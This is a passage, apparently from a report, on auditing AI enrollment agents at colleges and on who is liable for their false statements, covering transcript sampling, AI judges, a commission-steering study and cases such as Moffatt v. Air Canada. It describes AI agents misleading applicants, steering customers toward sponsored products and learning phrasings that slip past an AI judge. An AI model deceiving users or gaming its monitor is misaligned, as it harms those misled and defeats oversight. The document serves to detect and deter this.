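### How many transcripts to read after launch

Invented applicants will not ask everything real ones do, so the college also needs to read a random sample of real conversations. It will need a larger sample to catch rarer faults.

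Suppose that a share r of all conversations contain a fault, such as a false statement about cost. The chance that one randomly chosen transcript is clean is 1 − r, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, the college needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

If 1 percent of conversations contain a fault, a reader needs a random sample of 299 transcripts to have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If the reader finds no faults in that sample, the college can be about 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below 1 percent.

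Even if all 298 transcripts are clean, the agent could still be giving wrong information to just under 1 percent of the people it talks to, or nearly 500 out of 50,000. Ruling out a fault rate of one in a thousand would take about 2,995 clean transcripts. These figures assume that the reader catches every fault. A reader who catches 90 percent would need about 332 clean transcripts instead of 298.

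The average can also hide the most harmful mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of applicants ask about a professional license and the agent misleads one in five of them, so that 0.4 percent of all conversations contain this mistake. A random sample of 298 conversations would include about six about licenses and have a 30 percent chance of missing the problem. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the college would have to read 748 randomly chosen transcripts. If it first searched for conversations about licenses and sampled only those, it would need to read 14.

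A college should therefore draw a separate sample of conversations about the topics where a mistake would do the most harm, such as licenses, loans, credits and cancellation. It should also review conversations with people who decided not to enroll, since these may show what the agent says when it is losing a sale.

### What an AI judge can do

A language model can read every transcript, so auditors may be tempted to skip sampling. Allton reports that some commenters on the Medicare rule wanted transcripts partly because AI tools can review them more easily than audio. He suggests using such a tool to check every call for required statements and to find everyone who heard about a benefit that has since changed. These are good uses because both mainly involve looking for known facts or wording.

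Deciding whether a conversation was misleading is harder. Suppose an AI judge catches 90 percent of faulty transcripts and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 transcripts are faulty, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15 percent, even though the judge isn't especially bad. There are so many clean transcripts that the 5 percent it wrongly flags outnumber all the faulty ones.

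Such a judge is still useful for choosing which transcripts people should read. They would find 90 of the 100 faults by reading the 585 flagged transcripts, whereas without the judge they would have to read about 9,000 to find as many. But the college should not act on a flag alone, for example by sending the applicant a correction, because the statement being corrected would usually be true.

The same judge's flags would be right much more often at a company like Ashford, where 22 percent of relevant calls were misleading. It would flag 2,370 of 10,000 transcripts there, and about 84 percent of those flags would be correct. A vendor can therefore make a judge look good by testing it on transcripts of which half are misleading.

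It is also a mistake to read the share of flags as the fault rate. In the example, the judge flags 5.85 percent of transcripts although only 1 percent are faulty. The college can correct for this with a simple formula:

fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true fault rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the college believed that rate was 5.5 percent instead of 5, it would estimate a fault rate of 0.4 percent, less than half the true rate. When faults are rare, the random sample that people read gives a more trustworthy estimate and also reveals faults the judge misses.

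### Changing only the incentive

Even a careful count of an agent's faults doesn't show what caused them. The agent may give wrong answers about credits because the college's documents are confusing or because it is trying to enroll people. Better documents would fix only the first problem. Auditors can tell the two causes apart by holding the same conversation twice and changing only the agent's incentive.

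In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) tried something similar with AI travel agents, which may have a reason to recommend the trips that pay the highest commission. Liu instructed a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to maximize the booking site's commission as it wrote messages recommending flight and hotel packages. Each message had a plain alternative that listed only the package, price, commission rate and extras.

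A second language model, playing the traveler, read both versions. It rated how well the package seemed to fit, how much it trusted the message, how risky the purchase felt, and how urgent. A fixed formula then decided whether the traveler accepted:

(value − price) + budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency) ≥ threshold × budget

The formula also capped the message's effect at 5 percent of the budget, though no message reached that cap. For a traveler with $2,000 to spend, a message that raised the perceived fit by 0.5 would add 0.03 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $30. That is enough to sell a package that falls $20 short of what the traveler would otherwise accept.

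Liu compared 143 pairs. When Qwen2.5-14B played the traveler, it accepted 56.6 percent of packages after the sales message and 49.0 percent after the plain one. The decision was the same in 130 pairs. In 12 the traveler accepted only after the sales message, and in 1 only after the plain one. If the sales message had no effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 300 times.

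The net change is 11 out of 143, or 7.7 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveler, the change was 3.5 points, which came from only five changed decisions and was not statistically significant. In a larger set of 270 pairs, the change was 3.0 points and was statistically significant.

Liu proposes reporting this as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions." That claims too much, for several reasons:

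- The two messages differed in more than the incentive. One was a sales pitch and the other a bare list that even stated the commission rate. A friendly message from an agent with no commission might have sold just as well.
- Liu did write a version of the agent that was supposed to maximize the traveler's welfare, which would have been a much better comparison, but did not use it in this test.
- All the packages were close to the point where the traveler would change its mind. Among ordinary travelers, most of whom are not so undecided, the effect would be smaller.
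- The package was the same in both versions, so the test could not detect the most obvious kind of steering, which is recommending a worse hotel because it pays more.

No people took part either. Liu cites two experiments by other researchers in which a total of 2,012 people chose e-books. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time when an AI recommended books and 22.4 percent when they used ordinary search. Most didn't notice that the AI was steering them. Since the sponsored books were no better than the others, these experiments are stronger evidence that an AI seller can move real customers toward products that earn the seller more, without the customers noticing.

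#### A matched test for a college

TourMart's design is more useful than its numbers. A college could run pairs of conversations with the same model, documents and simulated applicant, adding a line such as "We judge you by how many applicants enroll" to the agent's instructions in only one conversation of each pair. The college would then compare how often the agent misled the applicant with and without the line.

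Testers should count false statements and missing facts, and ask the simulated applicant afterward what she thinks the degree costs and qualifies her to do. Comparing how many applicants enroll, which is roughly what TourMart measured, is not enough, because an agent could legitimately enroll more people by explaining evening classes better.

Suppose the college runs 500 pairs about licenses. In 460, the two versions do equally well. In 30, only the version with the incentive misleads the applicant, and in 10, only the other version does. The difference is 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points. If the incentive had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 times. This would be good evidence that the incentive was making the college's agent less honest, at least with simulated applicants.

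If the incentive came from training, deleting a line of instructions would not remove it. The college or its vendor would have to keep a copy of the model from before it was trained on enrollments and compare the two versions. The result would be harder to interpret, since training also changes the model's style and general ability, but a large rise in false statements would still be a warning.

Liu's study also shows why the tester should first check that both versions work. An agent that hardly says anything will make few false claims, even if it isn't honest. A simple word search classed 55.9 percent of the Qwen agent's messages as refusals or hedges, far above the study's limit of 20 percent. Liu tried Llama as a replacement, but its messages were typically six words long, and more than 80 percent of them contained internal codes for travelers or packages.

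### How an audit can fail

The simplest way for an audit to fail is for nobody to act on the results. Ashford promoted recruiters whose scorecards showed many non-compliant statements, and a better audit would not have changed that. A college can make the results harder to ignore by deciding the consequences before the audit begins. If a sample shows more than a set number of wrong answers about licenses, the software could automatically switch to an approved reply on that subject until someone outside the enrollment office approves the fix. Sending the results to an accreditor or regulator would also help, because executives could not later say they hadn't known.

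A less obvious failure occurs when the college uses the AI judge to improve the agent. If the college keeps the versions that get the fewest flags, it may select for misleading statements that the judge doesn't recognize. For example, "Your credits will transfer" might become "Students with your background are usually really happy with how their credits work out." Penalizing flagged statements in training can have the same effect.

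The college's own figures might not show this. In the earlier example, 1 percent of transcripts were faulty and the judge flagged 5.85 percent. Suppose the share of faulty transcripts doubles to 2 percent, but the judge now catches only 30 percent of them. It would flag 0.6 percent of transcripts correctly and another 4.9 percent by mistake. The total, 5.5 percent, would be lower than before even though twice as many applicants were misled.

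To catch an agent that has learned to get past the AI judge, people should keep reading a random sample of transcripts, including some the judge passed, and nobody should use that sample to tune the agent. If the readers start finding more faults while the judge finds fewer, the agent has probably learned to get past it. A second AI judge could help, though one built on the same model might miss the same things.

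Audits also miss omissions, because reviewers tend to focus on what was said. In the Medicare calls that covered a single plan, every sentence about that plan could have been accurate. CMS noticed the problem only because it counted the plans discussed. Similarly, if an enrollment agent doesn't mention that a nursing board in another state rejects the degree, an AI judge can't detect the omission from the transcript alone. It also needs the college's verified facts and a list of what an applicant in that situation should have been told, similar to the lists for the test conversations.

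Sometimes the record omits a whole conversation, such as a call with a recruiter after the AI agent hands the applicant over. CMS's requirement to record calls in their entirety is a sensible model, but a college would have to record everything from the first text message to the signature, and any calls in which someone tries to talk the student out of canceling.

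## Air Canada's chatbot and who pays for what an AI agent says

An audit can show that an enrollment agent misled people, but it doesn't determine who compensates them. The best-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned two plane tickets. It came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

### The refund a chatbot promised

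Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that said people could not apply after they had traveled.

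Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the lower fare on November 17. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but didn't explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

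Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Selling a service to Moffatt was enough.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently, meaning without reasonable care.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

The link was Air Canada's best defense on the third and fourth elements. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A school whose enrollment agent gives a wrong price but links to the right one would face the same objection.

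The airline also relied on its standard contract terms, but it never gave Rivers a copy. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, and Air Canada offered no other figure. With taxes and fees, the two tickets should have cost $979.48, so Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision does not bind American courts, and it leaves two questions open. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model invented the 90-day rule or an employee wrote it into a script. Rivers also didn't examine how the airline had tested the chatbot. A college that had run hundreds of test conversations could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a tribunal applying the same five elements would have to consider that argument.

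### The college and the sellers it controls

In the Ashford case, the San Diego County Superior Court applied a rule that makes this defense much harder. Under California's consumer laws, a business is liable for deceptive statements by sellers whose activities it has the right to control, even if it does not use that right. Written rules against lying do not protect the business unless they work. The judge added that an employer can condone deception without saying, "You are authorized to lie."

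A college usually has more control over an AI enrollment agent than over a human recruiter. It can read every message, forbid a subject or turn the software off at any time. A vendor may keep the detailed settings to itself, but the college still chooses to put the agent in front of applicants.

The California courts have described one narrow exception, under which a company might avoid liability if it made every effort to discourage misrepresentations, didn't know about them, and, once informed, refused to profit from the resulting sales and acted to prevent more. The judge found no later case in which a company had avoided liability this way. In one later case where the exception failed, the seller had refunded only one of seven buyers. Ashford met none of the three conditions, though it once forgave a student's balance.

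A college with complete transcripts could meet the last condition more easily than Ashford could, by refunding everyone who enrolled after a false reply. Few colleges would want to do this, but refunded students would have much less to sue over.

A simpler defense would be a line under the chat window that reads, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." This probably wouldn't work in California if the chatbot's reply were specific and false, because the judge in the Ashford case did not let vague disclaimers cancel out clear promises.

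#### Laws against blaming the AI

Two states have ruled out a version of Air Canada's argument in advance. Utah's provision first took effect in May 2024. Under the current version, anyone accused of violating a law that the state's consumer protection division enforces cannot use the defense that generative AI "made the violative statement."

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covers civil lawsuits more generally. It has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a labor federation among the bill's supporters, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet among its opponents.

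The law changes less than this opposition might suggest. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. A college that can't blame the software can therefore still blame the vendor. Students benefit mainly from not having to pay a lawyer to defeat an argument that had already failed in Moffatt's case.

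### The vendor

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule bars a company from giving substantial assistance to a seller when the company knows, or consciously avoids knowing, that the seller is deceiving customers in ways the rule prohibits. A vendor that keeps running an agent after reading complaints about false license claims could break this rule. A vendor that never looks at the transcripts is harder to hold liable, because conscious avoidance normally requires some warning that the company chose to ignore.

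The rule has other limits. It was written for telephone sales, so a vendor whose agent only texts would probably argue that it doesn't apply. Misled people can sue under the rule only if each has lost more than $50,000, which is more than many degrees cost. Everyone else depends on a state or the FTC to enforce it, and the FTC took no action against Career Step's vendor.

Students might also sue the vendor as the college's agent in the legal sense, meaning a person or firm that acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed this theory in *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applications. She ruled that Workday could count as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates, which people used to do.

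This was an early ruling that allowed the case to continue, and it interpreted employment law. But its reasoning fits enrollment agents well, since they take over work that recruiters used to do. A vendor that finds prospects, writes the pitch and answers questions looks much more like the college's agent than one that supplies a template for the college to fill in.

### The model's developer

The company that trained the underlying language model is the hardest of the three to hold liable. Large developers' usage policies forbid customers from using their models for fraud or deception, and a developer can cut off a customer who breaks them. But the policies are part of the developer's contract with that customer, and a misled student usually has no right to enforce that contract.

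Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. They also generally reject such claims when the only loss is financial, as it is for a student with a useless degree. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, but not purely financial losses. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

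Negligent misrepresentation does cover them, which is why Moffatt's claim succeeded. But Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, so the duty of care was easy to establish. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses has never dealt with the student and knows nothing about the college's nursing program.

The FTC has proposed another basis for suing AI companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would act against companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives and away from what users request or reasonably expect. The proposal is aimed largely at political bias, but its wording seems to cover an "enrollment advisor" secretly trained to maximize enrollments.

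The same proposal could help a college that wants to blame the model. Spencer Fane, another law firm, explains that wrong answers caused by real technical limits would not break the law on their own, though overstating a system's accuracy could. A college might argue that a false job-placement rate was such an error. That argument should fail, because the college is advertising its own degree and still needs a reasonable basis for its claims. The FTC could prevent the argument by saying so in the final version.

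### Four hundred students and three companies

Suppose Emma, the fictional enrollment agent of Lakeview College, wrongly tells 400 students that a counseling degree will qualify them for a license in their state. All 400 enroll, borrow and graduate before they find out the truth.

The Education Department cancelled an average of about $31,300 in loans per Ashford borrower in 2023, based on the totals in KQED's *Feds Cancel $72 Million in Student Loans at For-Profit College*. At that average, Lakeview's 400 students would owe $12.5 million.

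Who is at fault depends on how the false claim arose:

| What went wrong | College | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeview's own fact sheet was wrong | Liable | Probably not, unless it knew | Very unlikely |
| The vendor's update made Emma ignore which state a student lived in | Liable to students, with a claim against the vendor | Exposed, for carelessness and possibly as the college's agent | Very unlikely |
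| The fact sheet was right, but the model invented the claim | Liable | Exposed if it hadn't tested answers about licenses | Unlikely |

The college is liable in every row because it made the offer, took the tuition and could have checked the answer. Holding the college liable also means students don't have to find out whether a document, an update or the model caused the mistake, which they couldn't do without the vendor's records.

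The students would probably not recover the full $12.5 million. In a suit for negligent misrepresentation, each student would have to show that she relied on Emma's answer, and the college would argue that a counseling degree is worth something even without a license. If 300 students could prove reliance and a court valued the degree at half what they had borrowed for it, the damages would be about $4.7 million.

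Lakeview could then try to recover the damages from the vendor, but software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If the vendor charged $80,000 a year, the college would recover less than 2 percent of the damages under such a limit. The limit wouldn't bind the students, who never agreed to it, but they would need their own claim against the vendor.

Suppose the fiftieth student complains, Lakeview forwards her message to the vendor, and nobody changes Emma's answer. The case for the other 350 students then becomes much stronger, because the vendor has been warned, the college can no longer say it didn't know, and a borrower asking for loan cancellation has good evidence of recklessness.

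A state could also fine the college. For 400 deceptive conversations, California's maximum of $5,000 each would come to $2 million, while the Ashford rate of $18 a call would come to $7,200. Neither fine would necessarily help the students. In the Ashford case, the Attorney General of California's *[Proposed] Statement of Decision* called for $25 million in restitution on top of the penalties, but the judge awarded no restitution.

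### Would strict liability get rid of useful tools?

If a college had to pay for every harmful error its AI agent made, however careful the college had been, it might turn the agent off or limit it to simple questions, such as where to park. Students who needed help with a loan form at midnight would then be unable to get it from the agent.

A rough calculation shows that this worry is reasonable. Georgia State's texting assistant cost at most $15 per student. If one student in 1,000 received a wrong answer that cost her $31,300, the expected liability would be about $31 per student, at least twice the price of the software.

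But without liability, the student bears that $31 cost. The college may also find the software worth keeping even after paying for the error. If the software brought in 33 extra students per 1,000, as Georgia State's did among committed students, and each paid only $5,000 in tuition, the college would take in $165,000 and spend $31,300 on the error and $15,000 on the software.

Approved replies on the riskiest subjects would also make costly errors much rarer, and the college has to know these facts about its own product anyway.

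The objection is much stronger for advice tools that sell nothing. A high school or charity that offers a free chatbot for comparing colleges earns no tuition when the advice is good, so a single $31,300 claim might persuade it to stop. It also has no reason to exaggerate. A sensible rule would hold sellers strictly liable for what their agents say about the seller's own price, licenses, credits and refunds, and require only reasonable care from independent advisers. Some colleges would still be too cautious, but an agent that refuses to discuss licenses at least doesn't steer anyone into the wrong program.

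### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws by November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main attempts to override them came from the executive branch. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

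In July the FTC claimed in its proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, and no court had settled the question. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, so federal pressure can have an effect without a court victory.

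Congress has moved toward a narrower override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. It focuses on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

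The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable laws or rules for businesses that use AI. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. Under either version, California's and Utah's laws against blaming the AI and Maine's requirement that sales bots identify themselves would probably survive.

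A broader override could still remove those laws, but to protect Lakeview it would have to extend well beyond AI law, because California's rule about sellers under a company's control comes from consumer statutes and cases that have nothing to do with AI.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

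This could cover the agent that told a home health aide to sign by midnight and not to call her sister, even though it said nothing false. Regulators would have to decide whether a large student debt is significant harm. An honest mistake about a license probably wouldn't count as purposeful deception.

The fine would not go to the student. European consumer law is more useful to her because it entitles misled consumers to remedies such as compensation or an end to the contract. It bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, whether by a person or a program. It applies to businesses dealing with consumers, so a public university might argue that it isn't covered.

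### When nobody pays

A student with a good claim may still get nothing. Many American companies have customers sign arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker and usually forbid class actions. The borrower-defense rules that Congress revived in 2025 let colleges require these clauses if they explain them to students. If Lakeview required one, each of its 400 students would have to bring a separate case over the same sentence.

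Sometimes this backfires on the company, which often has to pay most of the arbitration fees. If Lakeview owed $2,000 in fees per case, 400 claims filed together would cost it $800,000 before anyone heard evidence. But someone would have to find the students and persuade them to file, and the college holds the list of who received Emma's message.

Insolvency is worse, because nobody can collect a judgment from a company with no assets. When Zovio sold Ashford, it promised to pay any liabilities from before December 2020, according to the Attorney General of California. Zovio can keep that promise only if it has enough assets left, and Law Commentary (2024) reported that the company argued on appeal that its fine was excessive given its financial condition. A young software vendor may have even less to collect. If the college fails, the government may cancel a student's federal loans at taxpayers'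 expense, but that doesn't return her savings or pay off a private loan.

Losses can also be too small to pursue. Moffatt spent about 15 months recovering $650.88 without a lawyer, and most people would have given up. If 5,000 people discover Emma's mistake after one class and each loses $1,500, their losses total $7.5 million. But hardly any of them will find a lawyer to take an individual case, and an arbitration clause may prevent them from suing together.

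A state can then be the only realistic plaintiff. Under Utah law, if a seller hides that its agent is AI, a court can order the seller to pay the money it earned through the violation to the people harmed. Those people don't have to sue, but the state's consumer protection division has to decide that their case is worth bringing.
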